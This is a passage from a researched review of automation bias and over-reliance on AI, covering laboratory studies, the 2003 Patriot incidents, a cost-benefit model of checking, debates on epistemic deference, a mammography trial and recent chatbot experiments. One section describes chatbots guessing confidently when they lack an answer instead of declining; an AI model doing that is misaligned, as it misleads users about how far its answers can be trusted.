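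Time pressure is harder to assess than either, because people in a hurry have good reason to follow an aid that is usually right, even if they then accept more wrong answers. To separate this reasonable reliance from bias, an experiment would have to vary the time available and also measure how much people gained from following correct advice. The comparison of Skitka's two groups measured that gain for the aid as a whole.

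### How far the laboratory results carry over

Several of the experiments tested students who took part for course credit and had learned the tasks that day. The studies of professionals were small: 25 pilots, 26 general practitioners, 27 radiologists. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine in a simulator also puts no one in danger. These weaknesses make the exact percentages unreliable, but they cast less doubt on the basic finding, which appeared in different professions and with different kinds of aid.

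A more serious problem is that the aids in these experiments failed more often than people would accept from a real fire alarm or diagnostic system. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events. The advice was wrong in 30% of the cases that the general practitioners saw, and in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten.

The frequent failures in these experiments could distort the results in two directions. They give people a reason to become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily someone would accept the first wrong answer from a system that has worked for years. The complacency research supports that concern, since people miss more failures when a system is more reliable. But real systems fail much less often, so the experiments overstate how many errors of this kind people make in a day's work. Skitka's 41%, for example, is the share of events people missed among those the aid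 failed to announce, which is easy to confuse with how often they make such errors at work.

How much people defer to a machine also depends on when they see its advice. All of the large effects came from experiments in which people saw the alert or recommendation before committing to an answer. Moes, Knox and colleagues (1999) found that when students made their own decision before seeing the aid's, 67% of them ignored it. This is under-reliance if the aid was more accurate than they were.

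Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" itself because it may misdescribe what causes these errors. They discuss omission errors with alerting systems, drawing partly on results from a health-care study. People who call a missed cancer over-reliance tend to respond with more training or new procedures, which Alberdi et al. argue do not address every cause. The objection applies to most of the experiments above, which recorded the final answer and inferred how people reached it. When a reader misses a cancer that the software did not mark, the results look the same whether she trusted the software, was distracted by marks elsewhere on the film or never saw anything suspicious.

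### The Patriot missile incidents of 2003

Discussions of automation bias often cite three incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving the Patriot, a US Army system that tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar without causing casualties. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

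Kahn and colleagues cite the Army's use of the Patriot as an example of commission errors, and argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its training and procedures. They contrast it with the Navy's use of Aegis, its shipboard combat system, where they say a bias towards the human and against automation caused harm.

The official inquiries support part of this. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry into the Tornado (2004), the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. They had been trained to react fast and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

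But the inquiry listed several other causes. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile and the rules for engaging one were both too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have signalled to the battery that the aircraft was friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew more information about the aircraft around them.

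These last two findings make the Tornado an imperfect example of automation bias, because some evidence that could have saved the aircraft never reached the people who fired. The inquiry's finding about training is a good fit with automation bias, but the inquiry did not present that bias as the cause of the deaths.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in 2005. It too found failures in identification and in communication between systems. It also said that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control. The Board noted that Patriot units had tracked friendly aircraft so many times during the war, possibly millions, that even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

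## Why do people stop checking, and when is that a mistake?

The US Army had trained the Patriot crews to trust their software, but Skitka's students followed false instructions even after a warning that their automated aid could be wrong. Researchers' two main explanations for such behaviour are that an automated cue seems to make the effort of checking unnecessary, and that people believe the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Under either explanation, skipping a check is a mistake only if the check would have been worth the time and effort.

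### A shortcut or too much trust

Mosier and Skitka argue that people let an automated cue replace the search for information because they tend to spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. People don't need a high opinion of the machine to take this shortcut. The students in Skitka's study, for example, thought their aid was less accurate than it was.

The other explanation is overtrust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. After the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

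Skitka and her colleagues found evidence for both. In one study, people who believed computers made better decisions were much more likely to obey a recommendation that contradicted the available information. In a later study, published in 2000, the same belief was only weakly related to commission errors. They think the results differed because the contradicting information was easy to see in the earlier study, whereas people who have to look for it depend more on their own vigilance and effort. This seems plausible, since saving effort doesn't explain well why people would ignore something in plain view.

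Parasuraman and Manzey combined the two accounts in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their view, overtrust leads people, consciously or not, to give the automated task less attention, especially when other tasks compete for it. A person may not look at the contrary evidence, or may look without taking it in. They also found that the bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis.

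When people look at evidence that contradicts a machine and still follow the machine, they may have neglected what they saw, or they may have considered it and given the machine more weight. In their synthesis, Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on which of these happens.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the automated cue without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person looks at that evidence and follows the cue anyway. The manager who sent her supplier the wrong date without looking at the contract showed the weak form. She would have shown the strong form if she had read 31 May in the contract but left 30 June in the letter because she assumed the assistant must know something she didn't.

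Both forms require accessible evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if a person with the expertise her role calls for could recognise the contradiction by making a proper effort, but not if finding it would have been unreasonably difficult, for example because of her workload. They apply this definition to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of targets, which analysts sometimes approved within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

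They regard weak automation bias as negligence and the strong form as epistemic deference. (They also object to such deference on moral grounds, which apply even when the machine is right.)

A sceptic might reply that the strong form is just rational deference. Someone who is unsure of her own answer and knows the system has usually been right has good reason to switch to its answer. On this view, it would be bias only if she were confident the system was wrong and followed it anyway, and it isn't obvious that people do that.

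Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a user's confidence in herself may affect how much she trusts the system, but not whether that trust is excessive, which depends on what the system can do. This is only partly convincing, because the user is choosing between her own judgment and the system's, so her accuracy matters too. If the system is more accurate than she is on the cases where she feels unsure, and she can't tell which of them it gets wrong, she should follow it in those cases, although she'll sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one. Jovchevski and colleagues would count those switches as bias, as they do in their main example, an experiment with pathologists, but the switches may be an unavoidable result of a good policy.

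Jovchevski and colleagues' second answer is better. They imagine a loan officer assessing a small business with irregular but legitimate income. He thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. An AI scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows the system learned from data containing few people with this kind of income, but he defers to it because it has generally served him well. They say that if his decision turns out to be wrong, we can call it biased however unsure he was. The condition about the outcome seems unnecessary. He ignored a specific reason to discount the score, and that would be a mistake even if the applicant would have defaulted.

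They also cite evidence that people will follow an AI system against their own firm judgement. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had players decide whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing how the stranger had behaved in earlier rounds. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of those in the control group cooperated anyway. When players received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI, 44% did so, while advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The sceptic could still call this rational if the players had good reason to think AI predicts strangers' behaviour better than experts do, but the label alone gave them little reason to think so.

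Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, particularly when the system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task and people can't check its output, or would need an unreasonable amount of time to do so.

### How effort changes over-reliance

If people skip checks to save effort, they should check more when checking is easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right about 84% of the time, so neither they nor the AI was much more accurate than the other.

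Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted a path from the start to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the error.

People accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as the effort theory predicts. The highlighted path reduced the number they accepted only in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too, but it had no clear effect there. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which take longer to check against the maze, worked less well than the highlighted path and apparently no better than no explanation.

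In a small exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents than when it was one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance isn't inevitable but is a strategic choice, in which people weigh costs against benefits, perhaps without being aware of it. The results show that people respond to effort and reward, but someone can respond to both and still check too little. We can also learn little about overtrust from these studies, because the researchers removed features that might have affected trust. For example, they always called the system "the AI" and told participants nothing about its accuracy. Unlike a maze path, a real explanation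 may also be incomplete or misleading, and often can't be checked by eye.

### When a check pays

A check can be worth very little to the person making it. The AI system was wrong on one maze in five, so even perfect checking would have earned a participant, on average, only an extra one-fifth of the bonus per maze compared with accepting every suggestion, which is ten cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. A participant who won't trace a path through a huge maze for a fifth of a cent is over-relying by the usual measure, but she may be making a sensible decision.

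In general, a check pays when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check

Suppose the manager's assistant gets 2% of contract dates wrong. If she reads the contract, she has a 60% chance of noticing a wrong date, which would otherwise cost $500. The check is worth 2% × 60% × $500 = $6 on average. If it takes $5 of her time, she should do it.

If the assistant improves and gets only 1% of letters wrong, the same check is worth $3, and she'd be better off skipping it. Over 1,000 letters, she would spend $5,000 on checks to prevent $3,000 of losses. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 1.7%.

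A manager who follows this policy will send ten letters with the wrong date. For each one, an investigator could correctly point out that the right date was in the contract and the manager never looked. But she still followed the better policy, so it is hard to tell from a single accident whether not checking was a mistake.

The formula leaves out two things. A check can do harm if it leads someone to reject a right answer. If the manager wrongly "corrected" 1% of the right dates, at $500 each, the average cost would be $4.90 per letter, which would cancel most of the $6 benefit. But checks also show how often the assistant is wrong, so if she stops checking altogether, she won't find out when its error rate rises from 1% to 3%.

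People rarely know these numbers, so they have to act on rough impressions. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how accurate a person thinks the model is, how accurate she thinks she is, and what she thinks is at stake. The two psychological accounts correspond to different mistakes. Someone who overtrusts the machine underestimates its error rate, while someone who takes the shortcut may have a fair idea of the error rate but doesn't consider whether this case is worth checking.

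### Which error rate, and whose loss?

The formula has to use the error rate for the kind of case at hand. Suppose the loan officer's scoring system is wrong for 1% of all applicants but 10% of those with irregular incomes. With the other figures from the manager's example, a check is worth about $3 for an average applicant and $30 for one with an irregular income. The officer said he deferred because of the system's good overall record, but that record comes mostly from applicants with regular incomes.

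Overall accuracy is especially misleading in medical screening, where it gives almost no indication of how often a program misses disease. Well under 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time while missing every cancer. A radiologist deciding whether to look again at an image needs to know how often the software misses cancers.

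*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment with 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The experiment used software set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With it, radiologists correctly cleared 326 of the 379 women without cancer, up from 255, but detected only 284 of the 379 cancers, down from 307. They detected 16 additional cancers but missed 39 that they had previously found.

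If every case counts equally, the software helped, because the radiologists got 610 cases right with it and 562 without it. They raised 71 fewer false alarms but missed 23 more cancers. If a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, they did worse with the software than without it.

The person who does the check may also not be the one who bears the loss. In the manager's example, the check was worth $6 at an error rate of 2%. If only $50 of the $500 loss falls on her and the supplier bears the rest, the check is worth 60 cents to her and still takes $5 of her time. She has no selfish reason to do it, although she and the supplier together would be better off if she did. In the maze studies, by contrast, the person who could check was also the one who lost the bonus.

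Sometimes people have a personal reason to follow a system they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict an offender's behaviour, but preferred to use them because this reduced their own risk. They also say that US doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs, may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licence. Neither case needs a psychological bias to explain it, because following the system may be rational for the individual even when it leads to worse decisions for the institution.

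### Should a better source replace your own judgement?

Sometimes a person can't check an answer independently but still has her own opinion. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with that opinion when a more reliable source contradicts it.

According to the track-record argument, a user should set aside her own reasoning when a source is reliably more accurate than she is, because adopting its answer gives her the best chance of being right and mixing in her own reasoning will only make her less accurate. Linda Zagzebski made this argument about human authorities, building on Joseph Raz's work. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends it to AI and calls the result "AI Preemptionism". On this view, when a user recognises an AI system as an authority on some subject, its output should replace her own reasons for or against a conclusion instead of being added to them.

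The argument is sound if nothing helps her tell when the system is wrong, as in the earlier example of 100 disagreements.

Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons:

- An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. If the manager has an email changing the contract's end date and the assistant has never seen it, its record with other contracts is no reason to ignore the email. Lange worries that a system's success will lead users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account.
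- People who replace their own reasoning find it harder to notice that an authority has become unreliable. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt.
- A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis no longer knows why she believes it.

The claim about hesitation fits a program that outputs a score better than it fits a chatbot, which can express doubt and give reasons. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning encourages people to see a chatbot as an authority and defer to it. If so, users may defer to a chatbot that lacks the track record Zagzebski's argument requires.

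Lange instead proposes a "total evidence" view, in which the user treats the AI's output as a strong reason and weighs it together with her own. On this view, the user should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if she has a reason that the system plausibly didn't take into account. Otherwise she should defer.

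In practice, the two views are closer than they sound. A preemptionist can reach the same conclusion as Lange by saying that the assistant isn't an authority on this contract, given the unseen email. If none of his four conditions applies, Lange also tells the user to defer, even if she has looked at the same evidence as the system and disagrees. The main difference is that Lange's user has to keep thinking about the question to notice when one of the conditions applies.

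That thinking can be valuable even when she's much less accurate than the system. Suppose an AI system is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions and a user on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is still right about 96% of the time, so she should follow it if she has to choose immediately. The total-evidence view and preemptionism both imply this.

But she can also use the disagreement to decide where to check. The system is wrong in about 3.9% of the cases where they disagree and 0.25% of those where they agree. A check with a 60% chance of catching a $500 error is worth about $11.65 after a disagreement and 76 cents after an agreement. If a check costs $5, she should check only when they disagree. Without an opinion of her own, she would have to treat every case alike, and at an overall error rate of 1% she would check none of them.

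| | Share of cases | System is wrong | Average value of a $5 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, if she forms no view of her own | 100% | 1% | $3.00 |
| She and the system agree | 79.4% | 0.25% | $0.76 |
| She and the system disagree | 20.6% | 3.9% | $11.65 |

So the track-record argument is a good guide to which answer to accept, but it understates how useful the user's own opinion is for deciding what to check. In this example, forming an opinion is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $1.37 per case. It is also much less useful if the user and the system tend to make the same mistakes, because then they will agree when both are wrong.

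Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when they shouldn't defer to it. He says some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that relying on such a system can improve results comes from a trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software helped radiologists detect suspicious areas and determined whether one or two of them read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in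 breast cancer screening* explains that mammograms the software rated as low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared after screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

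The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in the rate of cancers that appeared after screening was not (p = 0.41). The trial's main aim was to show that AI support didn't make this second rate much worse, and it succeeded. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the control group, and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

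Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. This makes the sensitivity figures less conclusive, because sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or afterwards, and finding more harmless cancers would raise it too. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

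The trial applied the reasoning behind the checking formula on a large scale. A second reading is a check, and the hospitals relied on the software to decide when the risk was low enough to skip it. The results were at least as good, with far less work. Anyone who calls this over-reliance and wants two radiologists to read every mammogram would have to explain what the extra readings would add.

But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the software didn't replace the radiologists' judgement. This arrangement is closer to Lange's view than to preemptionism, although the trial can't show which is better, because it had no group in which the software decided alone. A better overall result also doesn't mean that every radiologist relied on the software appropriately. Some may have missed a cancer because the software rated the mammogram as low risk, while others found enough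 additional cancers to outweigh those errors.

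## Do people defer to today's AI in the same way?

Experiments since 2024 have found that many people follow wrong advice from AI even when they could have found the error themselves, as pilots have done with cockpit automation. A newer finding is that people who consult a chatbot become more confident even when its answers are wrong, and almost stop saying "I don't know". But people also ignore AI advice that would have helped them, or never ask for it, and in a study of expert quiz players this was more common than following wrong advice.

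### What is new about a chatbot

Unlike a cockpit fire warning, a chatbot can give reasons for its answer, and they can read just as well when the answer is wrong. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that because fluent language normally comes from people, readers tend to see an understanding mind behind it, and that knowing it comes from a program may not stop them. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Their paper is a review and doesn't test whether this impression leads people to accept more wrong answers.

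Chatbot users also have less information to check an answer against. The pilots who saw the false fire alarm had five other indicators to consult, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule usually has only the reply. To check it, she has to find another source or work out the answer herself. More of the errors people accept from chatbots may therefore be ones they had no easy way to detect, and accepting those is over-reliance but not automation bias.

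Chatbots also often guess when they don't have the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate varies widely between models. If a model usually guesses when it doesn't have the answer, the fact that it answered is little evidence that the answer is correct.

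### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

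Participants could consult ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. The first experiment compared 238 people who could use the chatbot with 121 who could not.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
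| Chatbot available and set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, and it was 14 percentage points across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where participants left it closed, the fall was about 27 points on those where they opened it.

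Even so, the chatbot helped on balance. It was wrong about half the time, but average accuracy was about 51% with it and 46% without it. On these figures, if people behaved the same way at any error rate, the chatbot would have been useful as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

These results fit automation bias well, because anyone could have checked the answers with simple arithmetic. People's confidence also didn't reliably indicate whether they were right. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65 without it, and it was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

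In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people with unlimited time did (74.6%). Shaw and Nave nevertheless report that time pressure increased surrender relative to "cognitive offloading". They count it as offloading when someone rejects a wrong answer from the chatbot and then solves the puzzle, an odd use of the term because that person has saved no mental work. Most of the change they report came from people who rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

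In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because Shaw and Nave always combined money with feedback, we can't tell whether one or both made the difference.

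However, wrong advice still reduced accuracy when participants received rewards and feedback. Accuracy on the one puzzle each participant solved without the chatbot rose from 42.4% without rewards and feedback to 64.2% with them. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. The shortfall compared with working alone therefore grew from about 12 points to about 19.

Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This supports the overtrust explanation of automation bias, although a correlation can't show that trust caused the behaviour.

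### When people stop saying "I don't know"

While Shaw and Nave's experiments classed people's answers as right or wrong, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people answer at all. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, chosen partly because it got almost all of these questions wrong.

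In the last three experiments, some participants played for money. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the average share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with money at stake | AI, with money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
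| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it. The figures for the second experiment are lower throughout, perhaps because having to rate their confidence after each question encouraged people to guess.

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. With no money at stake, they answered 9.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without AI. Their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, two and a half times the 29.6 of those without AI, although the paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled". When money was at stake, average confidence was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without.

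Money made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and the share they answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people without AI got right. On these averages, a participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

Where money had a clear effect, it increased people's willingness to decline by similar amounts with and without AI, though with AI that willingness started from almost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money.

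They argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This doesn't follow, because participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. A right answer gained 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering makes money on average whenever someone is more than 50% likely to be right. A participant who was 73.5% confident was therefore acting reasonably on her belief. The belief was not absurd either, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were often right on five of the six questions.

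The loss of correct answers is harder to excuse, because people with AI got about 18 fewer questions right out of every 100. Many of them must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have answered themselves. Some had presumably seen the film and could have recalled the detail if they had tried. Accepting the AI's answer would then be automation bias, since they had contrary evidence in their own memory. For someone who had never seen the film, it was over-reliance at most. The experiments can't separate the two groups, because participants didn't answer before seeing the AI's answer.

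### Physicians, students and pathologists

People may take more care in their own profession than with puzzles and film trivia. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

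Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores seem to be averages over all six patients. If so, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice the overall difference, assuming the errors did no harm on the other three.

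The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they do worse than with no advice. It is better evidence that physicians who have taken a course on AI can still be misled by wrong advice. Because every physician in the trial had taken the course, it can't show whether the course helped.

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, studied how 342 Chinese undergraduates responded to ChatGPT's own errors rather than planted ones. Students answered each question alone, and two of the three groups then discussed it with ChatGPT for up to three turns before giving a final answer. Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations in the group that simply used it, and 39.7% in the group that also had to answer a short reflection prompt.

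In the older experiments, people who committed to an answer first were much less likely to be swayed. Ren's result suggests that answering first may give less protection against a chatbot that can give reasons for its answer. But the 62.4% seems to include students who had already made the same mistake as ChatGPT, so it probably overstates how many changed their minds.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same experts repeated the task with estimates from an image-analysis program, which made large errors on about half of the images. The researchers could therefore see who changed their minds. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a particular genetic test.

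In the 560 estimates made with AI, experts moved to the AI's side of that line 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560). The 560 include every case in which the AI was right, so this rate isn't comparable with Ren's 62.4%. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

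The AI also made the experts more accurate on average, even though it led to more harmful changes than helpful ones. Without time pressure, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 when they used AI. Both can happen because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, while a small move in the wrong direction can cross it.

The 7% may also include some changes that had nothing to do with the AI. These estimates are difficult, and an expert who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, may well give different answers. None of the experts repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often this happens. Still, the estimates shifted systematically towards the AI's, and the experts gave its figure nearly as much weight as their own.

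Half of the estimates had a 10-second limit. There were 19 harmful changes with the limit and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it. Like the puzzle experiment, this suggests that people in a hurry don't accept wrong advice much more often, although the resulting errors can be larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

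### Does it matter that the advice comes from AI?

In Klingbeil and colleagues' cooperation game, advice had a significant effect only when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an expert. This matters because these experiments would reveal little about AI in particular if people followed any confident adviser.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found no such difference. They showed 295 people 80 faces and asked which were real and which were computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. The researchers told some participants that the predictions came from AI and others that they came from people. On average, participants' answers matched 48.4 of the 80 AI predictions and 46.9 of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

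Pearson and colleagues also conclude that participants used the predictions strategically, because they agreed with 76% of the correct ones but only 43% of the wrong ones. That conclusion is mistaken, because people who ignored the predictions would show a similar pattern. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged about 67% of faces correctly. At that rate, someone who ignored the predictions would agree with about 67% of the correct ones and 33% of the wrong ones. The predictions raised both figures by about 10 points, so people moved towards the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

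The influence was modest, perhaps because participants could look at the face themselves and the predictions came without reasons. This result may differ from Klingbeil's because the tasks were different. People may believe that AI is better than experts at predicting strangers' behaviour, but no better than anyone else at judging a face.

### Ignoring advice that is right

The opposite problem, under-reliance, has an equally long history. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Later researchers found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Neither tendency is always a mistake. Avoiding an algorithm is under-reliance only when its advice was right, and someone who stops using a bad algorithm after seeing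 it fail has made a good decision.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment also found a good deal of under-reliance, although they emphasise surrender. When the chatbot was set to give the right answer, participants still got 29% of the puzzles wrong. About 4 points of that came from puzzles on which they rejected its answer. The other 25 or so came from puzzles on which they never opened the chat, assuming they did about as well on those as people without the chatbot. Participants couldn't know beforehand which puzzles the chatbot would get right.

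The clearest evidence of under-reliance comes from a quiz tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). In it, 23 experienced quiz players formed teams and chose AI teammates built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the human players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, the players' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% if the players had always picked the better of the two AI answers.

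Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they needed one, and abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had one. The percentages have different denominators, but under-reliance was also more common in absolute terms. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, teams missed about 22 correct AI answers and abandoned about 10 correct answers of their own.

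Both errors were rare overall, but much more common when agreement supported a wrong answer. If one AI teammate repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer 64.5% of the time. When both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. Relying on agreement made sense because it usually indicated a correct answer, but it can mislead when AI systems and people make the same mistakes.

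The players also had an advantage over most chatbot users because they found out the right answers as they went along. When the two AI teammates disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The confidence scores were little help, because players who went by them were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations could mislead too. Players tended to favour those that quoted the question or used similar wording, but signs that the AI had understood the question were a better guide to whether it was right.

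Another part of the tournament tested delegation. On quick-fire questions, an AI teammate could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game, and one team did after its AI, with 90% confidence, identified a figure in a work of art as Willy Wonka when the answer was Christ.

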